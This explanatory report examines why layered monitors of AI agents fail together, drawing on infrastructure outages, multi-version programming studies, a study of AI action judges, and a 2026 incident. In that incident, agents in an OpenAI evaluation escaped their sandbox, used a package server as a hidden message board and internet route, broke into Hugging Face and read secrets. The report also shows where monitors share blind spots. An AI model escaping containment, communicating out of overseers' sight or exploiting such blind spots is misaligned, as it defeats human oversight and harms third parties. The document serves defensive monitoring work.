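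The operators also had a more diverse source of information in neighbouring grid organisations, which still received accurate data and could telephone them. One neighbouring company rang at 14:32 to report that a line had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. The dead alarm system therefore did more harm than having no alarm system would have done, because the lack of an alarm looked like evidence that nothing was wrong and led the operator to discount a correct warning. A developer's staff could make the same mistake if one monitor raised an alert and four disconnected ones showed nothing.

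The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00 and affected an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report*. The Register (2004) described the alarm fault as a "silent failure" that investigators had listed among the direct causes. The fault alone was not enough to cause the blackout. NERC also blamed the untrimmed trees and a lack of effective help from the regional coordinators, and it held people and organisations responsible rather than a stalled program. The three line trips were also a common-cause failure, since the lines would have been extremely unlikely to trip within about half an hour of each other by chance.

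FirstEnergy's experience suggests that 0.035% is too low an estimate of the invented developer's joint miss rate with two routers. If 20% of each router's failures had a common cause, such as a message that stalls both routers, the rate would be about 0.13%.

### Microsoft's missing security logs, September 2024

Microsoft's failure occurred at the transport stage. Many of its cloud services use an internal monitoring agent, a small program (not an AI agent) that collects and uploads log records. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, engineers made a change to work around a limit in the logging service. The change triggered a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another indefinitely, and this gradually stopped the agent from uploading records.

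The rest of the agent kept collecting records and saving them on the local machine, and a restart would clear the deadlock and upload whatever was stored there. But local storage had a size limit, and on machines where it filled up before a restart, the agent overwrote the oldest records. Microsoft could not recover them.

The fault began at around 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024). Two weeks later, engineers introduced a partial workaround of periodically restarting the agent or the server. The losses continued after detection. The dates in Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) show that gaps began only on 14 September for Azure Virtual Desktop and lasted until 3 October for several other products.

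Having several separate products did not protect customers from the fault. It affected Entra, Microsoft's identity service, which records who signs in to what. Entra's records also feed three security products, Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud, and Help Net Security quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault affected this flow too. A customer that used all three might have counted them as three layers of protection against a stolen password, but none of them could examine a sign-in record that never left the machine that captured it.

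Microsoft followed its safe deployment practices when it made the change, but still took days to notice the problem. Customers had few signs of it, because the services stayed up, as Mitiga points out, and the logs were incomplete rather than empty. The missing records also led Microsoft to underbill customers for one product. The company said it had notified everyone affected, but Digitpatrox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies with missing data that had not been notified.

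The published accounts show that a single fault in transport can weaken many monitors, even when their names, purposes and analysis methods differ. The accounts do not establish that any intruder benefited. If layers C, D and E shared a collection program, the hypothetical developer's inventory should list it beside the log store, because losing either one could mean losing all three layers.

### OpenAI's telemetry rollout, December 2024

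The OpenAI outage of 11 December 2024 was different because its alerts worked. OpenAI ran its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which handles users' requests. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), OpenAI's post-mortem, explains that engineers were installing a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements, to better monitor the control planes.

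OpenAI had installed the new service to observe its clusters' control planes, but the service's settings caused every machine in a cluster to make resource-intensive requests to that cluster's control plane. Each request took more resources to process in a larger cluster. Thousands of machines made these requests at once, which overloaded the control planes in most of the large clusters and caused them to fail.

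OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, the system that converts names into network addresses, and DNS relied on the Kubernetes control plane. This dependency kept the data planes from working, although Kubernetes lets them run largely without the control plane. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, calls the dependency "hidden" and writes that the hosting company Render had a similar experience. An engineer who listed only "network" as a dependency for each service would have missed the reliance on the control plane.

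OpenAI had tested the change in a separate cluster the day before and found no problem, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size. During the rollout, the machines kept working with stored copies of the DNS records, which expired over about 20 minutes. This hid the damage while the change continued to spread. The many clusters all received the same change between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time.

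Alerts reached engineers at 3:13, three minutes before customers began to notice, and the engineers identified the cause at 3:16. The alerts had worked, but the engineers could not act on them right away because removing the telemetry service required the control planes, which were too overloaded to accept commands. The engineers had to shrink clusters, block some requests and add capacity before they could regain access. Full recovery took until 7:38.

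OpenAI promised more gradual rollouts, an emergency way into the control planes, and work to make the data planes less dependent on them. The incident took down its products, not its security monitors, but it suggests an addition to the invented developer's fault tree. If one deployment system updates all five layers, a single faulty update could silence them all. Even if this affected only 0.1% of events, the deployment system would be the second most important cut set, five times as large as the transcript service and log store together.

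### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure is one that someone who can respond will notice, for example because a page goes out or a product stops working, while a silent failure looks the same as a day without incidents. OpenAI's outage was loud, and Microsoft's loss of logs was mostly silent. At FirstEnergy, the server failures were loud to the support staff, who received pages, but the alarm failure was silent to the operators, who received none.

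Silence matters because a component's contribution to the joint miss rate depends on how long it stays broken as well as how often it breaks. Consider a log store that fails twice a year and takes almost no time to repair once someone notices:

- If staff notice within an hour, the store is down for about two hours a year, or 0.02% of the time.
- If they notice after three days, it is down for 1.6% of the time.
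- If they find out only through a monthly test, each failure lasts half a month on average, and the store is down for about 8% of the time.

The log store breaks equally often in all three cases. A developer that quotes an outage rate of 1% for a component should therefore be able to explain how it would know about an outage. Records of past outages are not enough, because they include only the outages somebody noticed.

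A heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm, can reveal some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, layer D could send a short message every minute to a separate program, the watcher, which pages a staff member if three minutes pass without one. The watcher can't reliably report a component's failure if its pages go through that component. If they go through the alert router, a router failure would silence the monitors and the watcher together. The watcher can fail too, so another program has to check for its heartbeat.

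Where the heartbeat starts and ends is just as important. It has to travel the same route as the real records, from the sensor to the person who receives the alerts. FirstEnergy's restarted server would have passed a check that the machine was on, and it did pass a check that the alarm process was running. A better check would have sent a test reading through the alarm software and confirmed that an alarm came out. Similarly, a heartbeat from the part of Microsoft's agent that collected records would have continued through the deadlock, because that part was still working.

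Even a heartbeat that covers the whole route leaves some failures undetected. If a layer loses one record in five, most of its heartbeats still arrive. Staff can catch the loss by numbering records at the source and looking for gaps, or by comparing how many records each machine sent with how many the store received. A heartbeat also can't show that a sensor never recorded a certain kind of event. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain settings in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building AI agents, did not produce the log entries that Microsoft's documentation described. The logging system could have been working normally throughout. To find such a gap, someone has to make the change and look for the record. Heartbeats also don't test whether a monitor correctly interprets the records it receives.

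The time limit also involves a trade-off. When a network fault at Azure interrupted its customers' connections in August 2025, the monitoring company Datadog expected little visible effect because its software stores records on the customer's machine until the connection returns. But Datadog warned in *Periodic network interruption communicating with multiple Azure regions* (2025) that the delays could still cause false alerts. A very short limit will produce many such alerts, which the developer's staff may start to ignore, while a long limit can leave a dead monitor unnoticed for longer.

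### Separate storage and append-only logs

A heartbeat alerts staff to a failure but does not recover any records. To preserve the records, a developer can send a second copy of its logs to storage that has different accounts, keys and administrators from the main log store. The second copy can survive an outage of the main store, a mistake by its administrator, or the misuse of a credential that works only on the main store.

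A second store does not help with records that were lost before they were copied. If it receives its records from the first store, any gap in the first appears in both. If the same collection program feeds both stores, a deadlock like Microsoft's would leave both incomplete. The copies therefore have to separate as close to the sensor as possible, and ideally different software should carry each one.

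The second copy helps with detection only if monitors read it. In the invented developer's case, layers C, D and E would need to switch to the second store automatically when the first went down. Even if they did, and the stores failed independently, the joint miss rate would fall only from 0.533% to about 0.503%, because the router would still account for 0.5 percentage points. The second copy would mainly help later investigations.

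An append-only log accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones, usually for a fixed period. This protects records that have already arrived from accidental deletion and from tampering by an agent that gains access to its own logs. However, the log can still store false records, miss records that never reach it, or go down.

When a log runs out of storage, it must either overwrite old records or reject new ones. Microsoft's agent overwrote its oldest records, an approach that destroys the history of an incident. An append-only log can't overwrite anything, so it has to reject new records, and monitors stop receiving information about the present. A developer should know which of these would happen in its own system and have an alarm that goes off well before storage is full.

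### The trade-off in centralised logging

Developers have good reasons to share collection software and databases between monitors, even though a failure in a shared component can silence several at once. Microsoft uses central tools to collect records from all parts of its online services, including application logs, access records and alerts from network sensors, and searches them for signs of security incidents. It argues that at its size, staff can't fix problems one machine at a time.

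One advantage of a central system is uniform coverage. A developer can set one standard for what every machine records, and compare the list of machines it owns with the list of those sending records. If there are ten separate systems, each team decides what to record and for how long, and a new machine may end up in none of them. A common monitoring baseline, which OpenAI plans to introduce, offers the same advantage.

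The other advantage is that analysts can link events. In the running example, the agent's chain of thought mentions a file it needs, a tool call reads a credential, and a machine opens a connection to an unfamiliar address. Each record may look harmless, since agents do these things all day, but all three in that order within a few seconds look like a theft. No layer that reads only one kind of record can detect this pattern. Linking the records is much easier when they are in one database with consistent timestamps and a common identifier for the agent's run.

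Centralisation can therefore lower the joint miss rate as well as raise it, depending on whether linking records catches more events than shared outages lose. For example, if monitors with separate stores jointly miss 2% of events, and linking their records in a central store would catch half of those, the joint miss rate is 1% while the central store works. If all events during an outage are missed, an outage affecting 0.1% of events raises the overall rate to about 1.1%, which is still well below 2%. An outage affecting 1% of events raises it to 1.99%, which removes almost all of the advantage.

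This comparison may make the central store look better than it is, because it assumes that outages are no more likely during an incident than at other times. An agent that damages the machines it runs on, or floods the logging system with records, could cause both the event and the outage. A central store is also an attractive target, since anyone with an administrator's credential for it can affect every monitor that uses it. But a team that runs one system well may have far fewer outages than ten teams that each run a small one, so the comparison depends on measured outage rates.

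A developer can keep most of the benefits of centralised logs while giving at least one layer its own short route for alerts. Layer D is the obvious choice for the invented developer. A fixed rule at the edge of the sandbox could check each connection against a list of permitted addresses, without waiting for the log store, and send alerts through a separate paging service. Layer D would still send its records to the log store so that analysts could link them with others.

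With this change, a router failure no longer silences every layer. If the new paging service is down for 0.5% of events, independently of everything else, and layer D still misses 10%, the joint miss rate falls from 0.53% to about 0.06%. This is less than half the 0.13% that the developer would get from a second copy of the router with the same software, and it requires no new monitor. The new route needs its own heartbeat, because staff who rarely receive an alert from it would not notice if it stopped working. The two routes can still fail together if the same deployment system updates the rule and the router, or if both page the same phone.

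## Why different monitors miss the same events

Suppose the invented developer gives each of its five layers its own collection software, database, alert route and administrator. No single outage can then stop two layers, but layers A and B could still miss the same events, because each uses an AI model to judge the agent's behaviour. If both use the same model and layer A judges an action harmless, layer B probably will too, even though A reads the agent's reasoning and B reads its tool calls.

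This kind of joint failure is harder to find than one caused by a shared router, because both monitors are working normally, their heartbeats arrive on time, and the system diagram shows them as separate.

### What two working monitors can share

| What the monitors share | How they can miss the same event |
|---|---|
| Transcript | It leaves out part of what happened, so neither monitor can know about it |
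| Training data | Both models learned from similar text that this kind of action is normal |
| Base model | Both monitors inherit its weaknesses, even if the developer later trained them for different tasks |
| Prompt or policy | It tells both monitors to allow this kind of action, or does not mention it |
| List of expected threats | Nobody thought of this kind of event, so nobody wrote a rule or an instruction for it |
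| Difficulty of the event | The evidence is so faint or ambiguous that most monitors miss it, however they work |

Monitors can work correctly and still miss an event that the transcript leaves out. Suppose an agent runs a clean-up script that another team wrote, and the script deletes a backup as a side effect. The chain of thought mentions tidying up, and the tool call contains only the script's name. Layers A and B both judge their inputs correctly but miss the deletion, and a better model in either layer would miss it too. Layer C's sensor could record the deletion because it observes the machine rather than the transcript.

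Layers that have no technology in common can still miss the same events if they were built from the same list of expected threats. For example, one security team may have written both an AI monitor's prompt and a fixed network rule from one list. If that list covers stolen credentials, deleted data and outside connections, neither layer is likely to react when an agent turns off a slow safety check in code that other teams use.

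*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what AI systems that write, defend and test software can have in common: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard used in the check. Buying a second model from another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the lineage, but both vendors probably trained on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem notes that a widely used engineering standard for independent verification requires technical, managerial and financial separation. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

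A monitor can also have the same base model as the agent it watches. Ghanem expects this to be a particular weakness, because a model is likely to classify the flaws it tends to produce as normal. The article presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment. A developer could test it by checking whether the monitor misses the agent's own flaws more often than similar flaws from other sources. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the monitor's verdict before forming their own opinion.

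### Seven safety techniques and their assumptions

Two layers may also rely on the same assumption and fail together if it is false. Dung and Mai looked for such assumptions by asking whether each of seven AI safety techniques could fail under each of seven conditions. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, collusion between AI systems, a model that learns early in development to fake good behaviour, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

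The three techniques that are easiest to adopt have almost the same weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer, a variant uses an AI model's preferences instead, and weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. Although the feedback comes from different sources, all three techniques need an evaluator that can recognise a good answer and a model that keeps behaving well in situations its training did not cover. In Dung and Mai's table, the same five of the seven conditions threaten all three techniques, and collusion threatens the two that use AI evaluators or supervisors.

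Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. Dung and Mai argue that debate could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering does not depend on a judge or on two debaters who might collude. A model that behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere is the only condition in the table that clearly threatens both techniques, and it threatens six of the seven techniques overall.

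Dung and Mai call their analysis of shared assumptions exploratory. They did not test any of the techniques or estimate how often the seven conditions occur. A developer could still draw up the same kind of table for its monitors before running any tests. For the invented developer, one row would be "the transcript is a complete record of what the agent did", which layers A and B both depend on and layer D does not.

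### Programs written by separate people

Better evidence that separate workers make the same mistakes comes from the 1986 experiment that Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program without discussing it with one another. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

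In a further million tests, 23 of the 27 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 shared failures, roughly a tenth as many.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0° or 180°. This mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37. The first version also failed all 37 of those tests, so using it as a backup for the second would not have caught any of these failures.

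Programmers made the same mistakes despite differences in location and experience. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, they gave "surprisingly similar" answers. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some cases are hard for everyone.

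The experiment covered only one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to others. They concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the technique disputed their work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

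### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

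Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where each program had failed at least one test. In 81 pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can cover them. Agents from several companies made this mistake in several languages.

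Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed errors that one program made alone, but not those that two of the three made together. The study used only one specification, so it doesn't establish how often programs share mistakes in other kinds of software.

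*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of tasks, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from one model, but still far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

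The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. When Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they often found the same underlying fault in programs that failed on different tests. But the 44% figure does not show how much of the shortfall comes from similar models, because the calculation treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard. Some of the shortfall may come from tests that any programmer would find difficult.

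### One rule layer and four AI judges

These experiments studied programming rather than monitoring, so they cannot give a joint miss rate for monitors. Yang's October 2026 preprint reports one for checks that examine each action an agent proposes before it runs. A check can allow the action, warn about it, block it or send it for human review. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

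The rule layer was a set of 174 text patterns. The four AI judges, one model from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, each read the proposed action and gave a verdict. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the Anthropic judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 8 of the same actions, and they both missed 7. A second Anthropic judge also missed 10.5%. If the two Anthropic judges' misses were independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but they both missed 29.

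Each of these judges missed 59 actions. The second judge missed 49% of the actions that the first one missed, nearly five times its normal miss rate. The rule layer missed 12% of the first judge's 59 misses, slightly less than its normal rate. The rule layer was a much more useful backup for the first judge than the second judge was, even though it was less accurate alone.

The rule layer and the judges both examined the text of the proposed action, so a shared input alone did not make their misses coincide. But the judges also had very similar instructions, so the study cannot show how much of their agreement came from the instructions and how much from the models.

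### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare different combinations of checks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the combination's average miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two Anthropic judges, g is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 5.2%, so the result is 1.32, meaning the two judges together are equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. For the rule layer and the first judge, the result is 2.06, slightly more than two because these two layers missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

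The lowest possible value, or floor, is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates and higher if they do not. Suppose one layer misses 50% of actions and another misses 5%, and the second layer's misses are all among the first's. The first layer then catches nothing that the second misses, but the formula still gives 1.62. Yang therefore reports the floor next to each result.

The table uses Yang's strict scoring, which counts an action as missed if the check sends it for human review instead of blocking it.

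| Combination | Dangerous actions that all missed | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The four judges together missed more actions than the rule layer paired with any one judge. A developer that described the four judges as four independent layers would overstate the number of independent layers by more than two. The 2.77 in the last row is very uncertain because it depends on only two joint misses.

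### A better layer that added nothing

A layer's accuracy alone does not show how much it will add to the others. Yang tested this by taking each possible group of three judges, finding the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counting how many of these an extra layer would catch. Over the four groups, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. (An action can count more than once, because it may escape several groups.)

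Yang then added a set of rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer still caught the same 86. Nearly all of its new catches were actions that all four judges had already caught, and none had escaped any group of three judges. A separate, crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but added nine catches, because it happened to match some actions that the judges did not find easy.

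The improvement also made the rule layer look less independent. On the set of actions where the cloud rules had most of their effect, the rule layer's combinations with single judges fell from 1.75–2.05 equivalent layers to 1.56–1.88. The number of joint misses did not change, but the rule layer made fewer misses of its own, so joint misses became a larger share of the total. A developer that used the number of equivalent layers as its target could therefore reject a harmless improvement.

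### Judges from different vendors

Using judges from different vendors helped little. Under strict scoring, pairs of Anthropic judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs that included the OpenAI judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44. This small advantage is doubtful because the OpenAI verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version or settings. Yang also tested a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions and recorded the model version for every verdict. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while its pair with the rule layer was worth 1.83.

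Similar training data could explain these results, but so could actions that are hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how the calculation measured difficulty and scored reviews. The data do not show which estimate is right, or that the remainder comes from a shared weakness in the models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) similarly concluded that seven safeguards on a language model did not fail independently, but that the correlation between their failures came mostly from difficulty.

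A developer may not know which models it is using. Yang asked for one version of an Anthropic model, but the service answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions with an older one. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each response. The same kind of substitution could leave two monitors using the same model even though the developer had set them up to use different ones.

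### When a judge asks for human review

The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review, while the other judges each sent between 2 and 17. If reviews count as catches, the OpenAI judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rises to an unremarkable 9.8% if reviews count as misses.

The choice of scoring also changed how much the judge appeared to add to the others. When reviews counted as catches, it appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Anthropic judges had missed, but it blocked only 13 of these and sent the other 8 for review. Yang found five conclusions that changed with the scoring, and in all five, counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that sent the most actions for review.

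Neither scoring method is always right. Flagging an action for review counts as a catch only if a competent person examines the action in time to stop it. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it could not test whether this would happen. A developer that counts reviews as catches should therefore be able to show what its reviewers do with the flagged actions.

### How far the results extend

Yang, the study's only author, had worked on the rule layer in earlier projects, and those projects also supplied the three sets of actions. The rule layer's developers had tuned it on one set and added rules after seeing its mistakes on another. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions on each of those two sets, but 53% on the third, which came from areas such as cloud identity that its rules did not target. Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses 53% of dangerous actions will let through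 about half of those the other misses. On the third set, pairing the rules with a judge beat pairing two judges in only one of 12 comparisons.

The study also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges were independent. A small sample may reveal no correlation even when there is one, so Yang set a stricter test before collecting the final Anthropic verdicts. Under this test, the odds that one layer misses an action must differ by no more than a factor of two depending on whether the other layer missed it. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed. For the OpenAI judge, the data were compatible with the odds of a miss being anywhere from about a third as high to ten times as high when the rules missed the action as when they caught it. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it because a pair of judges whose misses were clearly correlated also passed.

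The study also used actions written in advance, and nothing in it tried to get past the checks. An agent that adapts to its monitors can make them fail together, so results on fixed cases don't guarantee worst-case performance.

Yang repeated the test with 558 risky code samples that another team had written. The rule layer and the three Anthropic judges each missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means the layers' misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means they are independent, pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19 under strict scoring. Pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49. In the main study, those pairs had scored between 0.86 and 1.10. A judge's misses were still more independent of the rule layer's misses than of another judge's, but for both kinds of pair, multiplying the two miss rates would have underestimated how often both layers missed the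 same sample.

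## What each alert showed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Yang tested monitors on actions written in advance. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while some of OpenAI's monitoring systems were running. One incident isn't enough to estimate a joint miss rate, but the published accounts are detailed enough to trace most of the signals from their source to the staff's response.

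The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, so some may be impossible. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran for this purpose. From May onwards, agents in training runs and evaluations also used the server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

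### Six signals in eight weeks

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agent messages and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security tool detected a port sweep | Investigated, but let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found signs of an intrusion after Artifactory failed | Rebuilt Artifactory and resumed cyber evaluations two days later |
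| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | Cut off the agents and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool detected unusual identity activity | Began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials found by OpenAI matched Hugging Face's | Linked the two investigations and blocked the evaluation |

One team noticed the agents' activity in late May, at about the time agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone.

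In a port sweep, a program tries many network ports to find any that respond. Responders traced the sweep of 27 June to an ExploitGym run. They also concluded that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely right and came soon after agents had gained administrator access to the server on 26 June. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

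Heavy traffic from the agents brought the Artifactory server down late on 4 July. In the main text of its report, OpenAI writes that its monitoring systems raised an alert the next day, but in the report's table of events, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the server. If the table is right, they may have found the intrusion only because the server failed. They found an unauthorised user and other evidence of an administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than two days later.

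OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July. On 9 July, its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later found another route. The blocked attempt could have triggered an alarm, but OpenAI does not mention one. By the morning of 11 July, agents had obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face machine.

Hugging Face collects security records from its own systems and uses a language model to pick out likely threats. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that links between several of these signals led to the discovery of the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the attack.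 OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by the identities that Artifactory used to access other services. Staff traced this to ExploitGym too and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a central store and taken full control of a machine.

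On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had kept in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while responding to its own incident. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of OpenAI's account in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the break-in a week after the attack had ended.

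### The response decision as a shared dependency

Someone noticed the agents' activity in May, and in June the security tool raised an alert that responders correctly traced. OpenAI captured and analyzed these early signals, but the decision about what to do was the weak point. Every layer depends on that decision, because an alert achieves nothing if the people who receive it let the activity continue.

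Suppose staff at the invented developer wrongly allow 20% of detected events to continue, whichever layer raises the alert. With the original joint miss rate of 0.53%, about 20.4% of events then go without an effective response. A sixth monitor would barely change this figure, but halving the share of wrong decisions would reduce it to about 10.5%. The 20% is invented, and the calculation assumes that a second alert never changes the staff's decision. In practice it can. OpenAI's staff took the server offline because of the stronger evidence of 5 July.

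OpenAI does not explain the decision of 27 June. One likely reason is that a port sweep looks normal during a test of hacking skills. If so, staff could dismiss alerts from a host sensor, a network alarm and an AI monitor for the same mistaken reason, even though the three use different inputs and methods.

The responders identified the message board on 27 June. But when staff rebuilt the server in July, the board's existence and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", according to OpenAI. Staff therefore treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. They repaired the known flaws and reported one to the software's developer, then restarted evaluations with agents that were still inclined to look for ways out.

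Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from evaluations that began after the rebuild. The observation in May was perhaps a better opportunity to prevent it. According to Willison, training of a "highly persistent" experimental model began about two weeks later, on 11 June. That model later drove most of the attack, and it had trained while agents could still use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

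### What the alert of 19 July detected

The alert that opened OpenAI's main response came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Activity against OpenAI's own research systems triggered the alert, and OpenAI says that activity was neither part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face nor a contributor to it.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described how a model had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. In the next sentence, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily misread this to mean that OpenAI's monitors had detected the break-in.

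Detection, like independence, has to be judged against a specific event. OpenAI's published account describes no internal alert that revealed an agent breaking into another company while it was happening, but on 19 July one layer detected an agent misusing the identities of OpenAI's own services. A developer that counts this alert as detecting both events would overstate its ability to detect attacks on others.

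The alert helped the investigation by leading OpenAI to the Hugging Face credentials, but only because the agents also attacked OpenAI's systems in a way that the security tool could detect. Otherwise, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose records contained the name of OpenAI's server.

### Hugging Face's separate detection

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own records and staff, so a fault in OpenAI's monitoring could not have prevented the detection. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two companies connected. This is the incident's clearest example of a detection layer that did not depend on OpenAI's systems.

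OpenAI can't count Hugging Face's alarm as one of its own layers, because Hugging Face could raise it only once agents were attacking it. Another target might not have noticed. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI found these cases in its own review and said it would notify the services' owners, but it doesn't mention any of them having detected the access.

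According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security layers produced signals during the attack, but nobody linked them in time or raised their severity as they should have. Almost 58 hours passed between the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's machines and the agents' last action. Most of that time fell over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

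OpenAI's signals of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on Saturdays or Sundays. Neither company blames weekend staffing, and three dates are weak evidence. But having fewer staff on weekends could delay the response at two companies even if they share no equipment, so an auditor should ask about it.

During the investigation, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines. If a developer's analysts and automated monitors all depend on one hosted model, a similar block could leave the developer without either, and it might not discover this dependency until an incident.

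### Failed layers and absent layers

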